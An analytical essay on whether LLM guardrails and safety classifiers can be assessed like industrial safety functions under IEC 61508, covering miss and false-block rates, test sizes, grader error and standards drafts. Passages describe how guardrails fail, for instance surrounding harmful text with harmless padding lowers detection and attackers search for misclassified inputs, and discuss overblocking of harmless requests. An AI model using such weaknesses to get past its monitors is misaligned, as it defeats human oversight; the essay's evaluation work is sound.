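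The LongGuard results show how much the mix of input lengths could change the overall figure. If 90 percent of harmful inputs had about 250 words and 10 percent had 32,000, the average guardrail in the study would flag about 71 percent of them. If half were short and half were long, it would flag about 51 percent. These figures measure recall, but diagnostic coverage is weighted in the same way.

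A single coverage figure therefore needs an operational profile beside it, which describes the distribution of inputs for which the figure holds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports separate error rates for different kinds of input, such as one false-block rate for short prompts likely to trigger the probe by mistake and another for long random traffic. A customer can weight these rates to match its own traffic, which is impossible once a developer has averaged them. The weights go out of date when a new product feature or group of users changes the inputs. The relevant weights are also each input type's share of failures, which is harder to measure than its share of ordinary traffic because an operator sees a failure only when something has caught it.

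### Are false blocks safe failures?

A false block looks like a safe failure under the IEC 61508 definition, much like a safety trip that closes a valve when nothing is wrong. An analyst who accepts that reading would count false blocks in the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected.

Counting blocked harmless requests as safe failures perversely rewards overblocking. Suppose a guardrail handles a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, and misses 100 of the harmful ones without any check detecting the misses. If it also blocks 400 harmless requests, its safe failure fraction is 400 out of 500, or 80 percent. A second guardrail handling the same requests misses the same 100 but blocks 9,900 harmless ones, about 1 percent of them. Its fraction is 9,900 out of 10,000, or 99 percent. Under the limits for a complex single-channel device, the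 first would be restricted to SIL 1 and the second could be used up to SIL 3, entirely because it blocks more legitimate requests. Hardware designers can also inflate the fraction by adding parts whose failures are harmless, but those parts cost money, whereas a guardrail developer only has to lower a threshold.

Diagnostic coverage leaves out safe failures, which here are false blocks, so a classifier that blocks everything has a coverage of 100 percent. Coverage therefore means little without the false-block rate at the same threshold. Of Anthropic's two stages, the fast one alone missed 6.6 percent of the real overeager actions and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless tool calls. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4 percent of 10,000 real calls but raised misses to 17 percent. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found that stronger security often reduced usability in commercial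 products. In a test by the nonprofit SecureBio, which OpenAI reports, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests that it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for its predecessor, but the share of harmless requests that it allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 percent.

A false block may also not be safe. The definition concerns one hazard, and a refusal can create another, for example when a security team can't get help with a flaw that attackers are already using. False blocks can also lead people to remove the protection. On Microsoft's forum, a company moderator replying to Mujtaba (2026) recommended applying for access that disables content filtering, to avoid false blocks in production. Approval is limited to certain enterprise customers, but for those who get it the filter's miss rate becomes 100 percent. Process plants have the same problem when operators bypass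 a trip that closes the valve too often.

The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. When Anthropic's gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, so a false block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over, or the process ends if nobody is there. This makes a 0.4 percent false-block rate tolerable in long tasks, which it would not be if every block ended the session. The worksheet should give false blocks their own row and limit, and exclude them from any ratio that can raise the guardrail's integrity level.

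## Do existing standards let a learned classifier carry a safety integrity level?

IEC 61508 also governs which software techniques developers can use at each safety integrity level (SIL), so a completed worksheet would not be enough to give a guardrail a SIL. The edition in force advises against AI at SIL 2 and above. The next edition allows some learned software, but only together with a technical specification that ISO and IEC are still writing. Even then, most LLM guardrails probably won't qualify.

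### AI in the current and next editions of IEC 61508

Part 3 of the standard, on software, lists development techniques and rates each one for each SIL. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, point out that it does not recommend AI for SIL 2 or above because, they say, AI can make software harder to understand, predict, test and verify against its specification. They regard the rating as a ban in practice and find the standards for trains, process plants and machinery that followed IEC 61508 equally strict.

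Braband and Schäbe (2020) read the entry more narrowly in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. The entry's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and Part 7 of the standard describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them or supports maintenance. A control system that rearranged itself after a fault would be unpredictable, which would explain the rating. They consider AI that performs the control task itself to be a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault.

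If they are right, the current edition has no specific rule for a learned classifier that serves as the safety function. But in the diagnostic mapping from the previous section, a guardrail reacts to a fault in the language model, which is close to what the entry describes. ISO/IEC say the entry is under review for future editions.

The third edition sorts AI software into three technology classes, which the Part 4 draft defines (IEC, 2025). The draft scope of Part 1, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows the SIL concept for the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully claim SIL 2 for the processor and memory that run a class III classifier, but the claim would not cover any of the classifier's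 judgments. The draft scope of Part 3, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, lists all three classes in a garbled sentence that leaves the position of classes II and III unclear.

Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). IEC (2026) describes the AI passage in Part 1 as a clarification of scope and lists a separate annex with guidance on data-driven systems among the changes to Part 3.

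The specification that class II depends on is at an earlier stage. According to BSI, a joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is writing it as the TS 22440 series. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and DIN, the German standards body, still lists it as a project in *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its ISO/IEC committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new IEC 61508 in early 2027, so the standard may come out before the specification its class II rule refers to.

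### Usage levels and technology classes

Until then, the main guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, the technical report that the series will build on. It describes methods and problems but sets no requirements. Its classification scheme has two axes, one for how a system uses AI and one for how well existing methods can assure the AI. The last column below adds possible LLM counterparts, which are not in the report.

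| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible LLM counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; can make automated decisions | Classifier that blocks an answer |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, for example for diagnostics; cannot make automated decisions | Probe that only adds a warning |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can make automated decisions | Model that writes test prompts for a blocking filter |
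| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot make automated decisions | Model that writes test prompts for a warning system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Filter that reduces how often a separate safety function has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Chatbot isolated from the plant's controls |

On the other axis, class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which existing standards do not work and no known methods achieve that reduction.

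Combining the axes gives a table of what a developer can do. At levels A1 to C, existing standards apply to class I, and class II needs additional requirements that depend on the usage level. For class III at those levels, according to the table, no set of properties, with related methods and techniques, was known at publication to reduce risk sufficiently. Only level D allows all three classes, because the AI there cannot affect the safety function. Levels A1 to C assume that the model stops learning before it goes into service.

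One component can contain elements of several classes. In ISO/IEC's example, a neural network's C++ libraries are class I because engineers can review them like any other code, but the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely class II or III.

### Where an LLM guardrail would fall

The scheme does not mention LLM guardrails, so any placement is an inference from its definitions.

A classifier that can block a response makes an automated decision inside the safety function, so its usage level is A1. This holds even under the diagnostic mapping. ISO/IEC gives diagnostics as an example of A2, but that level excludes automated decisions. Anthropic's probe for tool results would be at A2 because it only adds a warning to them.

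Level C could suit a guardrail that works alongside conventional protection. ISO/IEC's definition of the level includes techniques that provide extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. Suppose an LLM agent operates a pump, and a pressure trip with its own SIL shuts the pump down at a fixed limit. A classifier that screens the agent's commands would reduce how often the trip has to act. At level C, the classifier would need no SIL, but the plant couldn't use it to justify a weaker trip.

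The technology class is harder to settle. The code around the classifier, which handles timeouts, thresholds and error messages, is ordinary software and belongs in class I. ISO/IEC note two problems with learned models. Training data replaces a written specification, so there are no individual requirements to trace and test, and the parameters of neural networks are often too complex to understand, analyze and verify. Neither problem rules out class II, for which ISO/IEC suggest compensating with careful test data. The data should cover every hazardous scenario and all its reasonable variations, be large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system, and give stable results when the input varies in expected ways.

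A narrow guardrail might pass. If an agent can send only 12 commands to a machine, each with a few numerical settings, a tester can cover the combinations systematically. This isn't possible for a classifier that has to judge any text in any language. The LongGuard results also suggest that current guardrails would fail the stability test, since adding harmless text around a harmful passage lowered detection. A guardrail for open-ended text therefore more plausibly belongs in class III, which has no recognized route to a SIL at any level from A1 to C.

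This placement could change because class III is defined by which methods exist, and the table reflects those available in 2024. TS 22440 could move some classifiers into class II by specifying methods that the technical report lacks.

### What ISO/IEC offer in place of a failure rate

In clause 10.2.5 of the technical report, ISO/IEC recommend statistical evaluation for models with many continuous inputs. They state that this yields "no hard upper bound for error rate". However, a tester can calculate a confidence interval on the maximum error for a given distribution of inputs, provided the test data sufficiently resemble the inputs the system will receive in production.

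That proviso is hard for guardrails to meet. A narrow interval calculated at service A in the previous section would have been wrong at service B, whose users sent different requests, and a larger sample from service A would have narrowed the interval without correcting it. ISO/IEC also suggest adding extra examples of rare, high-impact events to the data, in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This is a good way to find dangerous weaknesses, but the tester has to weight the results back to the real mix of inputs before using them to estimate the error rate in use.

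Clause 11.5.2 deals with fault models, the simplified descriptions of failure that an FMEDA relies on. "Output stuck on", for example, stands for many different physical defects in a driver. Analysts build a fault model by describing the system's elements and identifying the failure modes of each, for instance with a list of guide words. For machine learning, ISO/IEC list the data sets, the model, the learning process and the connection between the machine learning and safety life cycles as relevant aspects, but attach no failure rates to them. Applying a fault model to every element makes the analysis complete only at the chosen level of abstraction, so "semantic miss" can cover every wrong judgment without identifying which judgments will be wrong. ISO/IEC also recommend an FMEA of the training process to find sources of bias and limitation before deployment.

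Clause 8.5 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. The first corrupts the execution of the software, for example by overflowing a buffer, and existing IT security standards address it. The second, which includes prompts that get past a guardrail, makes a model compute a wrong answer while the software runs normally. ISO/IEC say that best practices and existing standards for non-AI systems are not sufficient for this second kind. They describe countermeasures such as training on adversarial examples, cleaning the input and combining several models, and cite research in which some of these defenses failed. They also caution that the properties that make a model resist attack can conflict with those needed for functional safety.

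The technical report does not cover how to control the attacker. The third edition of IEC 61508 has a similar limit. According to BSI, it requires analysts to consider malevolent actions during hazard and risk analysis, but refers to security standards such as IEC 62443 for protection against them.

### Should classification errors count against a SIL budget?

Braband and Schäbe think that an AI system can have a safety integrity level. The required level comes from a hazard analysis, which covers only the consequences of the control system failing, so it doesn't depend on how the system works inside. Only the assessment has to change. Because a learned classifier makes errors with some probability, they would allocate it part of the allowed rate of dangerous random failures.

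For example, a SIL 2 function that rarely has to act may fail on just under 1 percent of demands. If hardware failures account for 0.2 percentage points of that, the classifier can miss at most about 8 of every 1,000 cases it should stop. A SIL 1 function may fail on just under 10 percent of demands. Anthropic's tool-call gate let through 17 percent of a small set of overeager actions, so on those cases it would exceed the SIL 1 limit even without any hardware failures.

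The approach requires that the training data represent the conditions of use, that every copy of the system work in a similar environment, and that the assessor be able to examine the model and check it against established scientific theory. Braband and Schäbe considered relying on a record of successful operation instead, but that would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, which they say is hard to accumulate. Their worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. If the measurement follows a known normal distribution in each group, a short formula gives the probability of each kind of error. They call the example academic because it assumes the true model is known. Nobody has a comparable formula for the distribution of harmful text.

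ISO/IEC recommend almost the same procedure in clause 10.2.5, which is to analyze the model and then treat it as an ordinary mathematical model with probabilistic behavior. But they leave out the step in which the assessor assigns part of the failure budget to the AI. A tester who follows the clause gets an estimated error rate but no rule for converting it into a SIL.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022), from the German AI-auditing project ExamAI, argues by contrast that SILs can hardly work for AI, for two reasons. First, the standards never state how effective the software methods for each level have to be. Their numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults, so nobody can check whether methods for AI are as effective as those for conventional software. Second, a SIL 4 function may fail on at most one demand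 in 10,000, but models for common classification tasks typically err in between one case in 10 and one in 1,000, even after developers apply many established measures.

The first reason is stronger. The second rules out SIL 4, but the error rates that Adler and Klaes quote match the targets for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The second reason is also hard to reconcile with the first, because if the numerical targets do not apply to software faults, a classifier cannot fail to meet them.

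*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, compares the 80 to 99 percent accuracy of typical AI models with the hourly failure limits for rail systems. Accuracy is measured per decision, so the two are comparable only once the number of decisions per hour is known. If a model with 99 percent accuracy makes one safety decision an hour, and every error is dangerous, it fails dangerously 0.01 times an hour, a thousand times the upper limit for SIL 1. It would fall to that limit only if it made about one decision every six weeks, whereas a guardrail on a busy service may face a harmful request every few seconds.

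The disagreement turns on whether a wrong classification is a random or a systematic failure. Under the definitions in IEC 61508 it is systematic, because a classifier whose model and settings are fixed will normally make the same mistake on the same text until someone changes it. The randomness comes from which texts arrive. Braband and Schäbe's budget is therefore reasonable where difficult inputs arrive by chance, as bad weather does for a train's camera, but not where users search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

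### Assurance cases and AI safety levels

Adler and Klaes propose replacing fixed tables of methods with assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets a stated claim, with the evidence and assumptions written out so that an auditor can challenge them. In their example, a component uses an infrared camera to detect workers. This claim holds only if the workers' body heat is visible, so the argument may lead to a rule about what they can wear. A guardrail's operator could likewise claim a certain miss rate for short English prompts and state the assumption that longer texts and other languages go to a different check.

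The car industry has moved in this direction. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a clause on assurance arguments for AI systems, including the role of quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for a series to build on it, including a vocabulary and a set of general requirements that later parts can refine for methods such as machine learning. Railways are more cautious and, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

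An assurance case suits a classifier better than a fixed list of methods does, but it lacks the main convenience of a SIL, which is that it lets a buyer compare two trips easily. To compare two assurance cases, the buyer has to read both and judge whether their assumptions hold.

AI companies already have their own levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call these a potential analogue of SILs in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but the resemblance is limited. A SIL specifies how much a safety function must reduce a risk, whereas the companies' levels set out which model capabilities need safeguards, and they are voluntary commitments rather than an industry standard. An AI Safety Level of 3 therefore implies no failure probability and does not correspond to SIL 3.

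Feakins and colleagues suggest developing industry standards for the individual hazards within these levels, much as carmakers have integrity levels under ISO 26262. They propose this "despite long-standing reservations about SILs", and they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier AI. They would mainly borrow the practice of attaching agreed requirements to each level. They also criticize safety cases that rest on tests of the finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, rather than because it didn't crash in testing.

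Agreed requirements would be useful for guardrails even without a failure probability. An integrity level could require, for instance, that a separate team write the test set, that every configuration change be checked, and that the system respond in a fixed way to blocked or unreadable verdicts. But such a list would start with much less experience behind it than the lists of software methods in IEC 61508.

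### Which guardrail duties prevent "harm"?

All of this assumes that a guardrail performs a safety function. In functional safety, harm means only injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, and a safety function limits the hazards of some "equipment under control". Guardrails have a wider range of duties, some of which fit these definitions better than others. The assessments below are inferences from the definitions.

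| Guardrail duty | Harm under IEC 61508? | What comes between a miss and the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an agent's dangerous command to a machine | Yes | The machine's own protection |
| Stop an agent from deleting a company's files | Arguably, as damage to property | Backups |
| Stop text that encourages self-harm | Yes, as damage to health | The user's state and actions |
| Stop text that could help someone build a weapon | Yes, to third parties | Another person's intent, skill, materials and time |
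| Stop insults or copied text | Usually not | Nothing: the text itself is the offense |

The first duty fits well because a chatbot that operates a valve can be treated like any other control system, with the valve as the equipment and overpressure as the hazardous event.

Text that could help a third party harm people fits the definition of harm, but the method for setting a target does not work for it. The pressure trip's target was calculated from how often overpressure would occur and how often a rupture was tolerable. To set a target for weapons advice, an analyst would need to know how many readers would act on an answer, how many of those would succeed, and how many would have succeeded without it. Without these figures, the analyst cannot calculate whether the guardrail needs SIL 1 or SIL 4, even with a precise measurement of its miss rate.

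Under the same duty, ISO/IEC advise analysts to identify possible attackers and victims, and say that it can be appropriate to omit protection where the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. This exception might justify a weak filter against a user who tricks a chatbot into insulting him, but not against one who seeks weapons advice, because other people would suffer the harm.

The definition of harm may also widen. Feakins and colleagues report that safety engineers increasingly include some psychological harm, and that AI has added to a broader debate about which harms count. They see no agreement on which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should analyze, or on who should decide. Some published safety cases for AI cover only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while others include a model's ability to assist in making weapons. Users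 can already apply IEC 61508 to systems that protect equipment or products from economic loss. An operator could stretch that provision to cover deleted files, but would struggle to stretch it to cover insults.

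## Which failure rates can be measured, and how much testing does a target need?

An operator can hold a guardrail to a numerical target only after measuring how often it fails. The operator can get the failure rate for some rows of the worksheet from existing logs, but testing cannot measure it for others because nobody can define the cases to test.

### Four kinds of rate

Outages, timeouts and corrupted deployments are the guardrail failures most like hardware failures. They happen regardless of what users type, they show up in logs, and their past frequency is a reasonable guide to the future while the infrastructure and release process stay the same. An operator whose guardrail has gone down 6 times in 20,000 hours can report a rate of 0.0003 outages per hour. An outage that lets 50,000 requests through unchecked still counts once, because those requests are a single piece of evidence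 about how often outages begin.

The false-block rate depends on what users type, but an operator can measure it on live traffic. Suppose a guardrail blocks 4,000 of a million requests, and a reviewer reads 400 of those and finds 360 harmless. The false-block rate is about 0.36 percent, with a sampling error of roughly 0.01 percentage points. The review takes one person a few days, because every false block is among the 4,000 blocked requests and the rest don't need to be read.

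Misses are scattered among the other 996,000 requests, which the guardrail passed. Testers therefore usually measure the miss rate on labelled sets, which contain cases that someone has already judged harmful. Many such sets come from people looking for weaknesses. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) calls this debug testing and distinguishes it from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. The paper cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults would each appear once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. The number of weaknesses a team has fixed is therefore a poor measure of its guardrail's miss rate.

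Some failures have no defined population. Nobody can randomly sample the attacks that people will invent next year, or the hazards that a policy's writers missed. An operator can count past incidents of this kind but can't calculate a failure rate, because there is no known total to divide the count by.

### Why a fixed classifier can have a failure probability

The misses of a fixed classifier are systematic failures, but they can still be described with probabilities. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that a program is either correct or incorrect, but point out that its errors occur unpredictably because its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order. Zhao adds a second source of uncertainty: the assessor doesn't know which inputs trigger the fault.

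The probability of failure on demand is then a sum over the operational profile:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the probability that the next demand is the input x. F(x) is 1 if the guardrail misses x and 0 if it stops x. When the guardrail's output depends on chance, as with a language model that samples its words, F(x) is the probability that it misses x. For example, a classifier that misses 3 of 1,000 possible harmful texts has a PFD of 0.003 if all the texts are equally common. If those three make up a tenth of the harmful texts that users send, the same classifier has a PFD of 0.1.

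Pai (2025) proves in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a binary classifier's failure probability equals its generalization error, which is its expected loss on new inputs from the distribution it will be used on. Under zero-one loss, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the probability of a wrong answer. This probability includes false blocks as well as misses, so to obtain a guardrail's PFD, a tester has to restrict the distribution to harmful inputs, much as Pai considers only scenes that contain the sign a detector is supposed to find.

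This PFD differs from the electronic trip's because running seeded test prompts more often does not reduce a classifier's semantic misses, whereas more frequent proof tests lower the trip's PFD. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on software in safety functions, contrasts the standard's average PFD, which reflects proof tests and repair times, with a constant probability of failure at each demand.

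### How many failure-free demands a target needs

Suppose a guardrail's PFD is exactly p. The probability that it stops n independent harmful cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the PFD is below p needs enough cases that a guardrail at the limit would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a PFD below 0.01, this gives 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 tests. For small p, the required number is close to 3/p.

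| PFD to demonstrate | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The four rows are the upper limits for SIL 1 to SIL 4 in low-demand mode. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives rounded versions of these numbers. The standard's numerical targets do not cover software faults, so a guardrail that passes 299 cases has met a statistical target but has not achieved SIL 2.

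Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95 percent confidence means software worse than the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. This is easy to misread as a 95 percent probability that the software meets the limit. Finding that probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a belief about the PFD before the test.

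These are minimum numbers, and a guardrail that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. One with a true PFD of 0.005, half the limit of 0.01, has only a 22 percent chance of stopping all 299 cases, and one with a true PFD of 0.001 has a 74 percent chance. A developer who wants to pass on the first attempt needs either a guardrail far better than the target or a longer test that allows some misses.

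Ladkin's conditions for the calculation are that future inputs have the same distribution as the test inputs, the tester detects every failure, and the software returns to a defined initial state after each demand. A reactor protection system meets the last condition if it resets between shutdowns. A guardrail that reads the whole conversation doesn't reset between messages, so the tester should count each conversation as one demand. A test of 2,995 messages from 100 conversations then provides 100 demands.

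### What one failure costs

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of a nuclear reactor's protection software. The utility had agreed to run 5,000 simulated demands to show a PFD of 0.001 with about 99 percent confidence, although 4,603 demands without a failure would have been enough. Littlewood and Wright calculated how many demands the test would need if the software failed on some of them.

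| Failures observed | Demands needed for PFD below 0.001, 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 6,636 |
| 2 | 8,403 |
| 5 | 13,105 |
| 9 | 18,779 |

One failure adds 2,033 demands. At 95 percent confidence and a PFD of 0.01, one miss raises the requirement from 299 cases to 473.

The table assumes that the software stays the same, but a nuclear regulator would insist that the developers fix the fault. Littlewood and Wright object to simply repeating the original test on the repaired version, because this ignores an early failure, which is evidence against the reliability of the software as a whole. Under their Bayesian rule, if the failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must complete another 5,635 demands without failure. The requirement falls to 2,033 if the failure comes on the last planned demand.

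Unlimited retests also let a guardrail pass by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a guardrail on 299 fresh cases each, and every version has a true miss rate of exactly 1 percent. Each version has about a 5 percent chance of passing with no misses, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. If the team reports only the successful test, buyers will see 299 cases without a miss.

Even Littlewood and Wright's rule assumes that a repair doesn't introduce a worse fault. This is a stronger assumption for a classifier than for ordinary code, because retraining it on one missed case can change how it classifies many others.

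Many guardrails will miss at least one case in a test of hundreds of harmful cases. A tester can then estimate the miss rate and compare its upper confidence limit with the target. In Zhao's invented example, a billing assistant's serious failure rate must be below 2.5 percent of conversations. The estimated rate is 1.8 percent, but the upper 95 percent limit is 2.9 percent, so the evidence does not support acceptance. The assistant may still meet the target, and a larger test could show that it does.

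### Correlated cases, wrong profiles and updates

Test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If the guardrail stops one wording, it will probably stop similar ones, so each additional version provides less evidence than a new request. Survey statisticians approximate the loss by

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of versions of each request and r is the correlation between their results. For 3,000 prompts made from 100 requests with 30 versions each, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 194. If the guardrail stops all of them, the tester can claim a PFD below roughly 1.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

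The tester cannot calculate r from a test with no misses, because there is no variation to analyze. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show how to drop the assumption of independence and derive cautious claims for tests that may be correlated.

A test needs more than one wording of each request. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt moved a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The test should include wordings in proportion to their use, and the analysis should treat wordings of the same request as related.

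Pai's example shows how much correlation can matter. A camera on a taxiing aircraft takes 12 images, a neural network checks each one for a No Entry sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The system may miss a sign in at most 0.02 percent of taxi operations. If the images are independent, a network that misses the sign in 10 percent of images is good enough, because it would miss the sign in seven or more of the 12 images only 0.005 percent of the time. But consecutive images are nearly alike. If the network always missed the sign in either all 12 images or none, the system would miss 10 percent of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to verify that a system meets them.

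More testing can't correct the error caused by a wrong operational profile. Ladkin describes software whose safety function routinely fails in a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's operating records don't contain that combination. If a customer's plant occasionally produces it, the software will fail there, even though the plant's inputs are otherwise identical to those in the records. For a guardrail, suppose that 1 percent of harmful requests arrive in a file format missing from the test set. The guardrail might miss all of them, so a tester can't claim a PFD below 0.01 even after a million failure-free tests in other formats.

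An update changes F(x) in the formula, so a claim about the old version may not hold for the new one. Zhao counts the model's weights, system prompt, filters and routing as parts of the version, and would record the grader and its instructions separately, because changing them can change the measured rate while the service stays the same. ISO/IEC warn that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification as its behavior moves away from what engineers tested. Testers can rerun the old cases with little work because they are already labeled. But once developers have used the misses to retrain the classifier, those cases are no longer an independent sample, and testers need new cases to support a new claim.

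### How grader error swamps a small rate

All of these numbers depend on correctly judging whether each case was a failure. If 100 of 10,000 cases labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect guardrail will pass those 100 and appear to have a miss rate of 1 percent.

A grader that reads the service's answers causes the same problem. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader recognizes, and f the share of acceptable outcomes that it wrongly marks as failures. The observed rate q is then

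q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For example, a tester sends 100,000 harmful requests and 100 get harmful answers, a true failure rate of 0.1 percent. The grader recognizes 90 of these failures (s = 0.90) and wrongly marks 1 percent of the other 99,900 outcomes as failures (f = 0.01), adding 999. The observed rate is 1,089 in 100,000, almost 11 times the true rate. With the exact values of s and f, the formula gives the true rate: (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001.

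In practice, the tester has to estimate f. If f is 1 percent, an estimate of 0.9 percent would give a corrected rate of 0.21 percent, twice the true rate, and an estimate of 1.1 percent would give a negative rate. To estimate f with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points, the tester would have to check nearly a million acceptable outcomes by hand.

Having experts reread the 1,089 marked cases and discard the false alarms is much cheaper. This confirms 90 failures but doesn't recover the 10 that the grader overlooked. To allow for those, the tester can divide the confirmed count by s, the share of failures the grader recognizes, estimated from known failures. A grader that overlooks failures also makes a failure-free result weaker evidence. If it recognizes 90 percent of failures, showing a PFD below 0.01 takes 332 cases instead of 299.

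A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. As Zhao notes, agreement between graders cannot reveal a bias they share. Shared bias is a particular risk when the grader and the guardrail are both language models trained on similar data, because the grader may overlook the same cases the guardrail missed.

### Importance sampling for rare demands

Harmful requests may be so rare in live traffic that a random sample contains hardly any. If 10 requests in a million are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 30 million to find 299. Importance sampling reduces the work by selecting suspicious cases more often and correcting for it afterward. If an input x occurs in use with probability P(x) and the tester selects it with probability S(x), it gets the weight P(x) / S(x). A case that the tester selects 100 times as often as it occurs in use therefore gets a weight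 of 1/100.

Suppose a service has stored 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A screening model gives every request a score, and the 100,000 highest-scoring requests include 800 of the harmful ones. Reviewers read 10,000 requests from this group and 10,000 from the remaining 99.9 million. They find about 80 harmful requests in the high-scoring group. Each represents 10 requests in that group, which gives an estimate of about 800 harmful requests. A random sample of 20,000 requests from all the traffic would probably contain no harmful ones.

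The number of harmful requests in the remaining traffic is harder to estimate. There are 200, and the chance that the second sample includes one is about 2 percent. Usually, the reviewers find none and estimate 800 harmful requests in total. If they find one, it represents 9,990 requests, and the estimate rises to 10,790. The method is right on average over many samples, but the operator has only one result. Finding no harmful requests in a sample of 10,000 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with as many as 30,000 in the rest of the traffic.

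Zhao therefore recommends checking for extreme weights and warns that weighting cannot replace observations from regions the tester never sampled. The 80 harmful requests are also a small test of the guardrail. If it stopped all of them, the tester could claim a PFD below 3.7 percent for the high-scoring group. The PFD for low-scoring requests may well be higher, since the guardrail may also miss harmful requests that the screening model scored low.

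### From a miss rate to failures per hour

A busy guardrail works in high-demand mode, so the hourly target applies, even if a miss rate of 1 percent looks acceptable against the PFD limits in the table.

Consider a service with a billion requests a day, of which 10 per million are harmful. These are illustrative figures.

- The service receives 1,000,000,000 / 24, or about 41.7 million requests an hour.
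- At 10 per million, about 417 of them are harmful.
- At a miss rate of 1 percent, the guardrail lets through about 4.2 an hour, or 100 a day.

SIL 1, the most lenient level, allows fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour. The guardrail's failure rate is about 417,000 times that limit. To meet it, the guardrail could miss no more than about one harmful request in 42 million. Lohn made a similar calculation for image classifiers in 2020. At ten images a second, a classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach the lowest aviation level, which allows one failure in 1,000 hours.

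#### Is the comparison fair?

The conversion is arithmetically correct, but it treats every miss as seriously as a failed safety device. After a miss, the model may still refuse, or the reader may do nothing with the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, stress that safety is a property of a whole system in its environment, because that is where the hazards are.

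A fairer calculation would multiply the number of misses by the probability that a miss leads to harm. At 100 misses a day, harm would occur about once every 274 years if one miss in 10 million led to it, but once every 100 days if one in 10,000 did. The conclusion depends almost entirely on this probability, which is unknown for hazards such as weapons advice.

The result also depends on whether the rate is calculated for the whole service or for each user. The calculation uses the total for the whole service, while a SIL normally applies to one safety function on one piece of equipment. If the billion requests come from 100 million people, the average rate is 0.00000004 misses per user per hour, which is within the SIL 3 range. Someone who owned 100 million pressure trips, each failing at that rate, would also see several dangerous failures an hour.

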